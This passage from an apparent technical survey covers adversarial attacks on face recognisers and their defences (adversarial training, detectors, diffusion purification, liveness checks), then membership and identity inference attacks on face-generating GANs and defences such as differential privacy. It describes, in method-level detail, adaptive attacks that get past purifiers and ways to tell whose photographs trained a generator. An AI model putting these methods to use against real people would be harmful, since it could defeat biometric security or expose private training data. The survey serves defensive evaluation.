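On LFW, networks defended with StyleAT matched 11 to 15 percentage points more of the BoundStyle pairs than undefended networks. On VGG-Face the gains were smaller and the confidence intervals overlap; ResNet's gain at β = 3 was a single pair. DOA did nearly as well as StyleAT against DiffPrivate but usually made the networks easier to fool with BoundStyle. StyleAT did not noticeably lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, although the test was too small to detect a loss of a few pairs in a thousand.

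The paper reports its largest gains against a weaker attacker, who alters photographs using the original network without knowing that the operator has retrained it. In this setting, RepVGG matched 88.9% of LFW pairs under the strongest DiffPrivate attack, 50.9 points more than without a defence. The paper's introduction, however, gives the largest gain against DiffPrivate as 46.3 points. An attacker with white-box access to the retrained network reduced the gain to 12 points.

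Much of the larger gain may come from DiffPrivate transferring poorly between networks rather than from the defence. Shapira and colleagues built DiffPrivate images on convolutional networks and tested them on SwinT, an undefended network of a different design, which still matched 90% to 97% of the pairs. The white-box rows are therefore a better guide to what StyleAT adds.

These were all digital dodging tests. At the stricter thresholds of a border gate, fewer altered photographs would match, so accuracy under attack would be lower. StyleAT also trains a network to ignore changes in age and face shape, and the team did not test whether this makes impersonation easier. They point out that a face search engine retrained this way could still recognise many of the people who alter their portraits to hide from it.

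### Detecting altered faces with FaceGuard

A detector that screens pictures before they reach the recogniser tends to catch only the attacks it was trained on. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) trained an ordinary detector on three gradient attacks. It classified pictures from those attacks with 92% to 95% accuracy, but its accuracy on AdvFaces images was only 69%. On two other attacks, which warp the face or edit its attributes, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

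FaceGuard makes its own training attacks. Three networks train together:

1. A generator adds a perturbation to a real photograph so that a FaceNet recogniser no longer matches it to the original. One term in its loss rewards different perturbations for different random codes.
2. A detector learns to tell these altered photographs from real ones.
3. A purifier P predicts the perturbation, and the program subtracts it: x_pur = x_adv − P(x_adv). The purifier trains to make the face match again, stay close to the original and pass the detector.

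Training the generator and detector together exposes the detector to new perturbations as the generator changes. This raised the detector's accuracy on AdvFaces images to 99.8%, from 52% when it was trained on the output of an already trained generator.

In use, a picture that passes the detector goes straight to the recogniser, and a flagged picture goes through the purifier first. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that purifying only flagged pictures avoids the false rejections that altering real faces would cause.

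Deb and colleagues tested FaceGuard on LFW photographs that six attacks had altered to dodge ArcFace. The detector wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real photographs and missed 46 of 54,984 altered ones. Nearly all of those 46 were warped faces. At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace matched 34.3% of the attacked pairs without a defence and 77.5% with FaceGuard, so nearly a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. A login system can refuse a flagged picture, but a watch-list operator still needs to know who the person is.

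None of the six attacks took FaceGuard into account, so the 99.8% result does not show that it would stop an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker might train a generator to fool the detector itself. When the team did this, instead of using a separate discriminator, the detector's accuracy fell to 50%. The eyeglass team had also beaten a detector that had scored perfectly, by adding the detector's error to their generator's objective.

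In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) train a detector without using any attacks. They add random speckles, random blocks and soft-edged colour patches to real faces and use the results as training data. The colour patches go near the eyes, nose and mouth, where the team expects GAN-based attacks to leave odd colours. The detector scores many regions and keeps the highest score, because averaging could hide a small altered area. If one of 49 regions scores 0.9 and the others score zero, the average is only 0.02. They report that the detector generalised to eight gradient attacks and two GAN-based ones. The method depends on attacks leaving local traces, which an edit that smoothly ages the whole face may not do.

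### Purification with a diffusion model

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard diffusion-based defence for images. DiffPure cleans every picture without first checking for an attack. It adds a moderate amount of random noise to the picture, and a diffusion model then removes the noise in steps. If an attack has changed each pixel by at most 8 levels and the noise typically changes it by 40, little of the attack's pattern remains. The model fills in what a natural face would probably look like.

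The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack but not so strong that it erases the features that identify the person. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purification mostly smooths the perturbation away and rarely restores the original picture.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) added a blurring step in *Iterative Window Mean Filter*. Their filter, IWMF, picks a random square of three by three pixels, replaces all nine values with their average, and repeats this thousands of times. Faint perturbations often push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, so averaging largely cancels them. If five of the nine pixels rise by 8 levels and four fall by 8, the average change is less than 1 level. The full defence, IWMF-Diff, then adds noise and restores the face with a diffusion model.

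Purification relies on the attack making the picture look unnatural in some way. A face that StyleGAN3 has aged already looks natural, so there is no reason to expect the diffusion model to make it younger. In Shapira and colleagues' tests against attackers who ignored the defence, DiffPure raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points under the DiffPrivate attack but lowered it by up to 6 points under the BoundStyle attack.

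It also assumes a limit on the size of the perturbation. When Wang, Sun and colleagues doubled the limit for one white-box attack, its success rate against DiffPure rose from 17.4% to 92.8%, and against IWMF-Diff from 6.6% to 37.2%. A high-contrast patch is an extreme case of a large perturbation. Wang and colleagues' survey of physical attacks describes a defence against such patches, DIFFender, in which a text-guided diffusion model locates the patch and repaints that area.

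### Attacks designed to survive purification

Diffusion purifiers are difficult to test properly because the attacker needs a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the result on every run. *ADBM* (2024) reports that DiffPure's original evaluation approximated the gradient with a method that later researchers found to be flawed, and that the attacks those researchers proposed instead were still insufficient.

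Estimates of DiffPure's robustness fell as attacks improved. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts that DiffPure's designers reported 70.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and that a later evaluation put it at 45.8%. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that computed the gradient through an entire diffusion-based defence. It left an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, or nine of the 64 pictures tested, and took two days on two data-centre graphics processors.

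Wang, Sun and colleagues ran an adaptive test on faces, making 500 impersonation images from LFW photographs to fool InsightFace, a widely used recogniser. The ordinary attack ignored the defence, while the adaptive attack ran the image through it at every step. PIN, in the table, is an older purifier that compresses and rebuilds the face.

| Defence | Genuine users rejected | Ordinary attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
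|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 100% | – |
| PIN | 17.6% | 16.4% | 87.6% |
| DiffPure | 5.0% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| IWMF alone | 6.4% | 6.2% | 80.4% |
| IWMF-Diff | 3.2% | 3.2% | 77.4% |

The first two columns are nearly equal for each defence because the team chose the thresholds to make them so. The adaptive attack made DiffPure almost ineffective. IWMF-Diff did better but still let in more than three quarters of the impersonators. Some of its remaining protection came from randomness, since the attack's success rate rose to 92.0% when the team removed the random element.

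Even 77.4% may underestimate what an attacker could achieve with the true gradient. As printed, the adaptive algorithm computes the gradient at the purified picture and applies it directly to the input, as though the purifier had changed nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that this shortcut works well against blurring and JPEG compression but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean pictures. It may have worked against DiffPure here because the attack could run for up to 1,000 steps, far more than many attacks use, or because the purifier altered these faces only slightly.

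### False rejections and computing time

DiffPure's apparent protection against the ordinary attack came largely from a stricter threshold. At the recogniser's original threshold, the attack still succeeded in 69.4% of cases, while false rejections stayed at 0.4%. Wang and colleagues had to raise the threshold to cut the success rate to 5%, which also raised false rejections to 5%. In an office where 1,000 employees each log in once a day, the undefended system would reject about three genuine users a day and the defended one about 50.

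A detector's false alarms can also outnumber its correct detections when attacks are rare. FaceGuard wrongly flags 0.3% of real photographs. If 100 of every million pictures are attacks and FaceGuard catches them all, it also flags about 3,050 honest users, so only about 3% of its flags are correct. Purifying the flagged pictures instead of rejecting them limits the effect on honest users. ArcFace with FaceGuard still matched 99.81% of unaltered genuine pairs, compared with 99.82% without it.

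Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy for honest users. In Deb and colleagues' comparison, four versions of ArcFace trained for robustness matched 88% to 97% of unaltered genuine pairs. Under attack they matched 11% to 18%, fewer than the undefended network's 34%. StyleAT showed no visible loss of accuracy for honest users, but its tests used a threshold with ten times the false match rate.

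The defences add computing time at different stages. StyleAT requires about nine days on one graphics processor to prepare its training photographs, then up to four days on eight processors for each training run. Once trained, the recogniser runs as fast as before. DiffPure needs no retraining but took 3.4 seconds to clean one 112 by 112 pixel crop, whereas IWMF alone took 0.36 seconds. A delay of several seconds might be acceptable when somebody opens a bank account, but not for crowd surveillance.

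### Liveness checks and control of the camera feed

A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a print, screen or mask, for example by asking the person to turn their head. Controlling the camera feed means ensuring that the recogniser receives the picture the camera took. The table shows what each measure can stop, judged by what it examines rather than by measured success rates.

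| Attack | Liveness check | Control of the camera feed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered file sent in place of the camera's picture | Fails if the attacker can swap the picture after the check | Stops it |
| Printed or on-screen face | Designed to stop it | Does not stop it |
| Adversarial eyeglasses or patch on a live wearer | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Altered photograph enrolled earlier | Does not stop it | Stops it only if enrolment also uses the controlled camera |

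Most attacks that redraw a whole face, including A3GN, Adv-TGD and BoundStyle, have been digital. A sealed camera at a border gate would block the digital image, but not a printed copy of it. An operator has far less control when customers open accounts on their own phones, because an attacker can modify the phone to send a stored file as if it came from the camera.

A liveness check confirms that somebody is present but does not establish who they are, so it does not stop Huang's enrolment attack or Kim and colleagues' generated dating profiles.

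Adversarial eyeglasses defeat both measures because the wearer is alive and the camera records the scene correctly. Sharif and colleagues suggested having people take their glasses off, which is harder to enforce with a surveillance camera than at a gate. Neither measure applies to a search engine that copies photographs from the web, since it has no camera of its own and has to recognise people in whatever pictures they have posted.

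## Telling which photographs trained a GAN

The attacks described so far use a generator against a face recogniser. In membership inference, the attacker targets the generator, trying to find out whether a given photograph was in its training set.

Learning that a photograph was used to train a GAN can reveal sensitive information about the person in it. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), which presented the first membership inference attacks on generative models, gives the example of a face generator trained on a database of criminals, where a positive result could expose somebody's criminal history. A regulator could use the same test to support a suspicion that a company had used personal photographs unlawfully. Hu and colleagues cite a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that classes a successful attack as a confidentiality violation.

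The face generators in these early experiments were GANs from 2015 to 2018, mostly trained on between about 1,300 and 20,000 photographs. The results provide little evidence of how much current generators leak about their training photographs.

### Ranking photographs by the discriminator's score

GAN training repeatedly shows the discriminator the same real photographs, and a large discriminator can memorise them instead of learning what real faces have in common. This overfitting makes the discriminator score the training photographs higher than other real ones.

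Hayes and colleagues' white-box attack uses those scores. The attacker has the trained discriminator and a pool of photographs that includes the training set, and knows that the training set contains n photographs. The attacker runs the whole pool through the discriminator and labels the n highest-scoring photographs as members of the training set.

Suppose the pool holds ten photographs and four of them are members:

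| Rank | Photograph | Discriminator's score | Member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.97 | Yes |
| 2 | B | 0.94 | Yes |
| 3 | C | 0.88 | No |
| 4 | D | 0.81 | Yes |
| 5 | E | 0.74 | No |
| 6 | F | 0.66 | Yes |
| 7 | G | 0.59 | No |
| 8 | H | 0.41 | No |
| 9 | I | 0.35 | No |
| 10 | J | 0.20 | No |

The attacker names A, B, C and D. Three of the four are members, so the accuracy is 75%. Four photographs picked at random would include 1.6 members on average, so the chance rate is 40%. Because the attacker names as many photographs as there are members, each missed member (F) means one wrongly named photograph (C). The 75% is therefore both the share of members found and the share of named photographs that are members.

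### Attacking without the discriminator

Hayes and colleagues devised a black-box attack for cases where a developer publishes only the generator or only its pictures. The attacker builds a substitute discriminator by training a new GAN on images from the target generator. This discriminator learns to rate the target's images as real and the new generator's images as fake. If the target generator has overfitted, its images resemble its training photographs more than they resemble other photographs, so the new discriminator tends to give the training photographs higher scores. The attacker then ranks the pool as before.

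This attack requires no knowledge of the target's parameters or architecture. The best results took 50,000 training steps, each using 32 generated images (1.6 million in total), and about 42 minutes on one graphics card. A simpler attack, which ranked photographs by their average pixel distance from the generated images, did no better than guessing.

### Results on Labeled Faces in the Wild

Hayes and colleagues attacked three kinds of generator. DCGAN is an early GAN built from convolutional layers. DCGAN+VAE adds an encoder and also learns to reconstruct photographs. In BEGAN, the discriminator reconstructs each image, and its loss depends on how accurate the reconstruction is.

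One training set contained every LFW photograph of the ten people who appear most often, and the other was a random tenth of the collection. The table gives the accuracy of the attacks after up to 400 passes through the training data.

| Training photographs | Generator | White-box | Black-box | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | DCGAN | 98% | 63% | 12% |
| Ten people | DCGAN+VAE | 97% | 63% | 12% |
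| Ten people | BEGAN | 60% | – | 12% |
| Random tenth | DCGAN | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| Random tenth | DCGAN+VAE | 100% | 38% | 10% |
| Random tenth | BEGAN | 62% | – | 10% |

The team left BEGAN out of the black-box tests because it did not seem vulnerable. That was true for CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, where the white-box attack was 19% accurate compared with 10% by chance, but not for faces, where its accuracy was five to six times the chance rate.

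The random tenth is the better test of whether an attacker can recognise individual photographs. In the other training set, all the members show the same ten people and none of the non-members do, so a discriminator could score well just by recognising those ten faces. The 63% may therefore partly measure how well it recognises people rather than individual photographs.

At 40% accuracy on the random tenth, the attacker named 1,323 photographs and was right about 529. The other 794 came from 11,910 non-members, a false-positive rate of 6.7%. At that rate, if the same 1,323 members were in a pool of a million photographs, fewer than 1% of the named photographs would be members. The perfect white-box result doesn't have this weakness, because every photograph the attacker named was a member.

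### Attackers who already know some members

Hayes and colleagues also tested attackers who already knew whether some photographs were in the training set. On the random tenth of LFW, an attacker who knew 20% of the training set (264 photographs) raised the black-box accuracy from 40% to nearly 60% by adding them to the images the new discriminator learned to rate as real. An attacker who knew 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members reached 60%. A simple classifier trained on the same knowledge, without a new generator, reached 50%. When the attacker knew only some non-members, the classifier did no better than chance.

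Some of this gain may consist of photographs the attacker already knew. If the known members, 30% of the total, stayed in the pool and the attacker named them all, finding 60% of the members overall would mean finding only 43% of the unknown ones (30 of the remaining 70 percentage points). That is little more than the attacker found without any help. The chance rates given for the simple classifier, 12% and 14%, suggest that the known members did stay in. If all the members stay in the pool, removing 20% of the non-members gives a chance rate of 12%, and removing 30% gives 14%, although the paper assigns the two figures the other way round.

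According to the paper's introduction, black-box attacks can recover "over 80%" of a training set. That figure comes from a test on retina scans in which the attacker already knew 30% of both groups. Without this knowledge, accuracy on the scans was 22%, compared with 20% by chance.

An attacker who does not know the exact size of the training set can instead set a minimum score, because Hayes and colleagues found that the photographs ranked highest were the most likely to be members. In the example of ten photographs, a minimum of 0.9 picks out A and B, both of which are members.

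### Long training and small training sets

The white-box attack on the ten-person DCGAN was 80% accurate after 100 passes through the data and 98% accurate after 400. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on DCGAN+VAE stayed between 10% and 20% for about 250 passes and then climbed to 80%. This pattern is consistent with overfitting. As a simple precaution, Hayes and colleagues propose that developers run the attack during training and stop training when the pictures look good but the attack's accuracy is still low.

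*LOGAN* denies that its generators trained for unrealistically long. It argues that GANs need hundreds of passes through the training data to produce good pictures, and that the original DCGAN and BEGAN papers used more updates, after adjusting for the amount of data. In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) reply that the LFW faces shown in *LOGAN* were not visually pleasing, and that attackers are more likely to target generators that work well.

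The effect of training-set size is harder to judge from the LOGAN experiments. The black-box attack's advantage over chance shrank as the training set grew, and almost vanished when the set made up 90% of the pool. But random guessing is already 90% accurate at that point, so no attack could beat it by more than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of members and non-members in most of their tests.

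### Distance to the nearest generated image

GAN-Leaks does not need a discriminator. It rests on the idea that a generator can usually reproduce its training photographs more closely than other photographs. For a photograph x and a target generator G_v, the attacker looks for the most similar image the generator can make:

R(x | G_v) = the generated image y with the smallest distance L(x, y)

The distance L combines the squared pixel difference with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to approximate how different two pictures look to people. A photograph with a small distance is more likely to have been in the training set.

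How well the attacker can search depends on access:

- If the attacker can only collect generated images, the search takes the nearest of 20,000 of them.
- If the attacker can choose the latent codes, the program adjusts the code step by step to bring the image closer to the photograph.
- If the attacker has the generator's parameters, the program can also use gradients, which makes the search faster and more accurate.

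When the attacker can choose the codes, L also includes a small penalty on unusual ones. Without it, the search might reproduce a photograph using a code that the generator would almost never receive in normal use.

### Calibration with a reference generator

Some photographs are easy for any generator to reproduce, such as a face without glasses or a hat in front of a plain wall. The distance for such a photograph is small even if it was not in the training set. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a reference generator G_r, which they train on similar photographs that do not overlap with the target's. The calibrated distance is

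L_cal(x) = L(x, R(x | G_v)) − L(x, R(x | G_r))

Suppose a plain portrait has a distance of 0.10 from the target generator's best image and 0.09 from the reference generator's. A portrait with a patterned hat has distances of 0.30 and 0.38. With a threshold of 0.20 on the raw distance, the attacker would call the plain portrait a member and the hat portrait a non-member. Subtracting the reference distance from the target distance gives calibrated distances of 0.01 for the plain portrait and −0.08 for the hat portrait. The target reproduces the hat portrait better than a similar generator does, so the hat portrait is more likely to be a member.

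Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack later made the same kind of correction with many stand-in models. GAN-Leaks uses only one, which takes less computation but gives a rougher estimate of how hard each photograph is to reproduce.

### Results on CelebA

Chen and colleagues tested up to 20,000 celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attacker rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how the AUC changed with the number of training photographs for PGGAN, the GAN that made the most realistic faces in these tests. These attacks did not use calibration.

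| Attacker's access | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images only | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Generator's parameters | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

When a GAN was trained on a thousand faces, even an attacker who saw only its output could identify nearly all of them. With 20,000 faces, the same attack was little better than guessing. LOGAN used a random training set of 1,323 photographs, which is at the vulnerable end of this range, so its black-box results probably overstate the risk for larger collections.

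With the discriminator, though, an attacker could still do well at 20,000 photographs. The next table compares LOGAN with calibrated GAN-Leaks at that size.

| Attacker's access | Attack | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images only | LOGAN | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Generated images only | GAN-Leaks | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Choice of latent codes | GAN-Leaks | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
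| Generator's parameters | GAN-Leaks | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Discriminator | LOGAN | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

For three of the four GANs, the discriminator leaked far more than the generator. But the discriminator has no use after training, and Chen and colleagues say developers normally discard it. An attacker would have it only if the developers published the whole GAN, for example to let others train it further, or if somebody stole it. LOGAN's near-perfect white-box results therefore show the danger of releasing the discriminator more than the risk of releasing only the generator, as is usual. VAEGAN is the exception, probably because it learns to reconstruct each training photograph, which ties the generator itself closely to those photographs.

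Calibration helped most when the attacker had the generator's parameters. It raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.68 on PGGAN and from 0.63 to 0.76 on VAEGAN. The text gives the VAEGAN gain as 0.2, but the difference between these figures is 0.13. Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the AUC on DCGAN stayed at 0.55.

The figures in this comparison also come from the one of two ways of choosing the training set that made the attack easier. The AUCs before calibration match those from tests in which the team put either all or none of a person's photographs into the training set. When the team chose photographs at random, the uncalibrated AUC on PGGAN was 0.54 instead of 0.59. As with LOGAN's ten-person set, some of the apparent success may come from recognising people rather than the particular photographs used in training.

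An AUC near 0.5 can still hide a few members that an attacker can identify with confidence. Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023) looked for such members in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*. Their attack trains a network to tell the generator's images from fresh real ones, then applies it to the photograph in question. To explain why this should work, they assume that the generator's output G mixes the general distribution of real images P with the training set T:

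G = (1 − β) · P + β · T

Dividing by P gives G/P = (1 − β) + β · T/P, so ranking images by G/P gives the same order as ranking them by T/P. An image that is unusually likely under G compared with P is therefore unusually likely to come from the training set. Real generators are more complicated, and Olagoke and colleagues use the result to explain why the attack beats chance, not to show that it is the best possible.

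The attacks were tested on four GANs trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The AUCs were barely above 0.5, but at low false-positive rates the attacks found two to six times as many members as guessing would. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, six times as many would still be only 0.6% of the members.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the outcome of training. Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*. A random training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes,

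P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain a certain photograph and D′ not, and let S be all the trained models that would lead an attacker to call the photograph a member. The left side is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

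With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. This limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and at the same false-positive rate the inequality sets no limit on the share of members an attack can find. The guarantee covers one photograph at a time, so it is weaker for a person with many photographs in the training set.

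Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the network. At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for each photograph, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the result. If the limit is 1, the program scales a gradient of length 5 down to a fifth, which limits how much an unusual photograph can change the network. In a GAN, only the discriminator handles real photographs, so only its training needs these changes. The generator learns from the discriminator, which is already private, and further computation on a private result cannot weaken the guarantee.

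### What the guarantee costs in image quality

Hayes and colleagues tested an early method that adds noise to the discriminator's internal values instead of its gradients. On the ten-person LFW set, the white-box attack did no better than chance at ε = 1.5 but was up to 85% accurate at ε = 28.3. They consider ε below 10 acceptable, but the generated faces were very poor in that range.

Even the low values of ε did not guarantee the generator's privacy. *Generating Artificial Data for Private Deep Learning* (2018), which describes a later version of the method, acknowledges that in practically all GANs the guarantee does not carry over to the generator. It would carry over only if the generator learned from the discriminator's noisy output alone, without access to its inner workings.

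Chen and colleagues added noise to the gradients of PGGAN and chose the largest amount that still gave good-looking faces. This lowered the AUC of their strongest attack from 0.68 to 0.59, while the FID (lower is better) rose only from 14.9 to 15.6. Training took ten times as long. The resulting ε was above 10 billion, which made the formal guarantee worthless, so the tests are the only evidence of protection. For the other GANs, they report that the method always lowered image quality to an unacceptable level. The method also helped little where the leak was worst, with 1,024 training photographs, where the AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.90.

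*Mace* (Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) describes another failure. Researchers trained a classifier on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures generated by a differentially private GAN at ε = 100, already a very weak privacy guarantee. The classifier correctly identified fewer than 20% of real test pictures, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among the ten categories.

Sebag and colleagues measured the tradeoff at stricter settings, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which are much easier to imitate than faces. They attacked each GAN using its discriminator's scores. The second column below follows from the inequality above, and the AUCs are for standard training. Adaptive training varies the number of discriminator updates per generator update to compensate for the noise.

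| ε | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Attack's AUC | FID, standard training | FID, adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 0.74 | 5.1 | – |
| 10 | No limit | 0.53 | 39.7 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.50 | 101.8 | 34.1 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.49 | 183.2 | 73.2 |

This attack was close to chance even at ε = 10, where the privacy guarantee alone provides almost no protection. A developer who cares only about known attacks could therefore choose a loose setting and get better images. Adaptive training cut the FID by more than half at every setting, but even at ε = 10 the FID was more than three times as high as without privacy protection.

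### Regularisation

Regularisation makes a network less able to memorise its training data, but doesn't guarantee any particular level of privacy. Hayes and colleagues tested two kinds on LFW. Dropout randomly disables half of the discriminator's connections at each training step. Weight normalisation separates the length of each group of weights from its direction. The table shows the white-box attack's improvement over random guessing for training sets drawn from either the 10 or the 500 people with the most photographs.

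| Defence | 10 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Weight normalisation | 88% | 46% |
| Dropout | 70% | 23% |

Weight normalisation made little difference and often made training unstable. Dropout more than halved the attack's advantage on the larger set, but it also meant the GAN needed many more passes to produce plausible faces.

*Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports an attack AUC of 0.729 on an undefended GAN trained on LFW. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar images, reduced the leakage, and the faces looked about as good as before.

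Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020) designed a GAN specifically to resist membership inference in *PrivGAN*. They split the training set at random into N parts and train a separate generator and discriminator on each. An additional network P sees a generated image and guesses which generator made it. The generators minimise

Σ { V(Gᵢ, Dᵢ) + λ · E[log Pᵢ(Gᵢ(z))] }

V is the usual GAN objective for the i-th pair, and Pᵢ is the probability that P assigns to the correct generator. If a generator memorises its own part of the data, P can recognise which generator made its images, and Pᵢ is large. With two generators, the logarithm is 0 if P always identifies the right one with certainty and −0.69 if it can only guess. Training lowers the logarithm, which pushes the generators towards images that could have come from either part. The weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to realism.

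Mukherjee and colleagues report that this protected against several white-box and black-box attacks, including LOGAN's. Classifiers trained on the generated images did nearly as well as those trained on images from an ordinary GAN. But the protection has been shown only in those tests. Xu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on PrivGAN, point out that methods of this kind have no formal guarantee, which could be a problem when a hospital or company has to satisfy a regulator.

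## Telling whose face trained a GAN

LOGAN and GAN-Leaks test one particular photograph. Somebody who wants to know whether a company trained a GAN on their face may have other photographs of themselves, but not the ones the company used. *This Person (Probably) Exists* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack for this case, called an identity membership attack. It needs only generated faces, so it works even if the developer has deleted the discriminator.

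Webster and colleagues give the example of a biometrics company that publishes a generator trained on its customers' faces. A competitor with photographs of its own customers could find out which of them also use the first company.

### Counting the names

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker draws up a list of suspects and trains a recogniser to name them, using photographs that the GAN did not train on.
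2. The attacker generates λ faces for every suspect on the list.
3. The recogniser gives each generated face the name of the suspect it most resembles.
4. The attacker counts the names and flags every suspect whose count exceeds a threshold.

The recogniser is a closed-set classifier, so it gives every face a name. If the names were spread evenly, each suspect would be named λ times. Webster and colleagues tried thresholds of λ, which flags anyone named more often than average, and 10λ.

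Suppose the list has 100 suspects, and the GAN trained on three of them: Ana, Ben and Carla. With λ = 2, the attacker generates 200 faces and the thresholds are 2 and 20.

| Suspect | In the training data? | Times named | Above 2? | Above 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 61 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | No | 9 | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | 5 | Yes | No |
| Eva | No | 4 | Yes | No |
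| Finn | No | 3 | Yes | No |
| 94 others | No | 1 each | No | No |

The lower threshold flags six people, including all three who were in the training data. Its precision, the share of flagged people who were in the training data, is 50%. Its recall, the share of people in the training data that it flags, is 100%. The higher threshold flags only Ana and Ben, which gives 100% precision and 67% recall. Picking names at random would give 3% precision. Dev's count might be high just because he looks like Ana.

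### Few people in the training data

Webster and colleagues ran the attack on GANs trained on parts of VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. Their list had 8,631 suspects, so with λ = 2 they generated 17,262 faces per attack. The table gives precision and recall at the higher threshold of 20. LSGAN is an older design, and their version had about a tenth as many parameters as their StyleGAN.

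| People in training | Photographs | Precision by chance | StyleGAN | LSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.35% | 24.6% / 56.7% | 49.1% / 93.3% |
| 58 | 20,000 | 0.67% | 40.5% / 51.7% | 80.3% / 84.5% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 1.29% | 69.5% / 36.9% | 8.6% / 2.7% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 2.55% | 75.5% / 16.8% | 7.7% / 1.8% |
| 440 | 160,000 | 5.10% | 42.9% / 2.7% | 16.7% / 0.7% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 10.2% | 14.3% / 0.3% | 10.0% / 0.3% |

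With 58 people in the training set, the percentages for LSGAN work out to 61 flagged names, 49 of them correct. With 880, the attack was close to guessing on both GANs.

But the higher threshold could hardly have worked with 880 people in the training data. Even if every generated face had perfectly matched one of them, an even spread would have given each person only 19.6 faces (17,262/880), just under the threshold. The lower threshold is the fairer test there, and it did little better. On StyleGAN it flagged about 2,150 people, including 269 who were in the training data. Picking the same number at random would have included about 220.

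These tests can't separate the effect of more people from that of more photographs, because each person had roughly 350 photographs throughout. Results on a second collection, CASIA-WebFace, suggest that the total number of photographs matters too. When LSGAN was trained on 33,000 photographs of 220 people from that collection, all 20 people the attack flagged were in the training set, compared with 17% expected by chance. On VGGFace2, the attack failed with half as many people but 40,000 photographs. Webster and colleagues suspect that their LSGAN was too small to memorise that many.

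### People with more photographs than the rest

A large and varied training set does not protect someone who appears in it far more often than others. Webster and colleagues trained StyleGAN on 300 photographs each of 80 people and 20 photographs each of 2,000 others. At the higher threshold, the attack flagged 32 people, 18 of whom were in the group of 80. That is 56.2% precision, compared with 0.93% by chance, and 22.5% recall. The precision may understate the leak, because flagging one of the 2,000 others counted as a mistake even though that person was in the training data too. LSGAN leaked slightly less, with 47.8% precision and 13.8% recall.

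Such imbalances are common in photographs collected from the web. MegaFace, another large collection, has from 3 to about 2,000 photographs per person.

Repetition may also explain why a GAN can reveal whose face it was trained on without revealing whether any one photograph was used. GAN-Leaks barely beat guessing on the images of a GAN trained on 20,000 portraits. LSGAN's worst leak came after training on 20,000 photographs of only 58 people. The two experiments used different GANs, so the comparison is loose. Still, a generator trained on hundreds of pictures of a face can learn the face and draw it in a new pose.

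### Stopping earlier, and what the attack needs

Training for too long made the leak worse. StyleGAN's image quality, measured by FID, stopped improving after about 17,000 training iterations, but the attack's precision kept rising. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the FID levels off. They also recommend training on many people with similar numbers of photographs of each, which a developer could do by capping the number per person. None of these measures provides a guarantee like that of differential privacy, and a GAN may already leak some identities by the time its FID levels off.

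The attack can only identify people on the attacker's list. In the tests, the list included everybody the GAN had trained on. If a real attacker's list included none of them, the recogniser would still output names, and every flag would be wrong.

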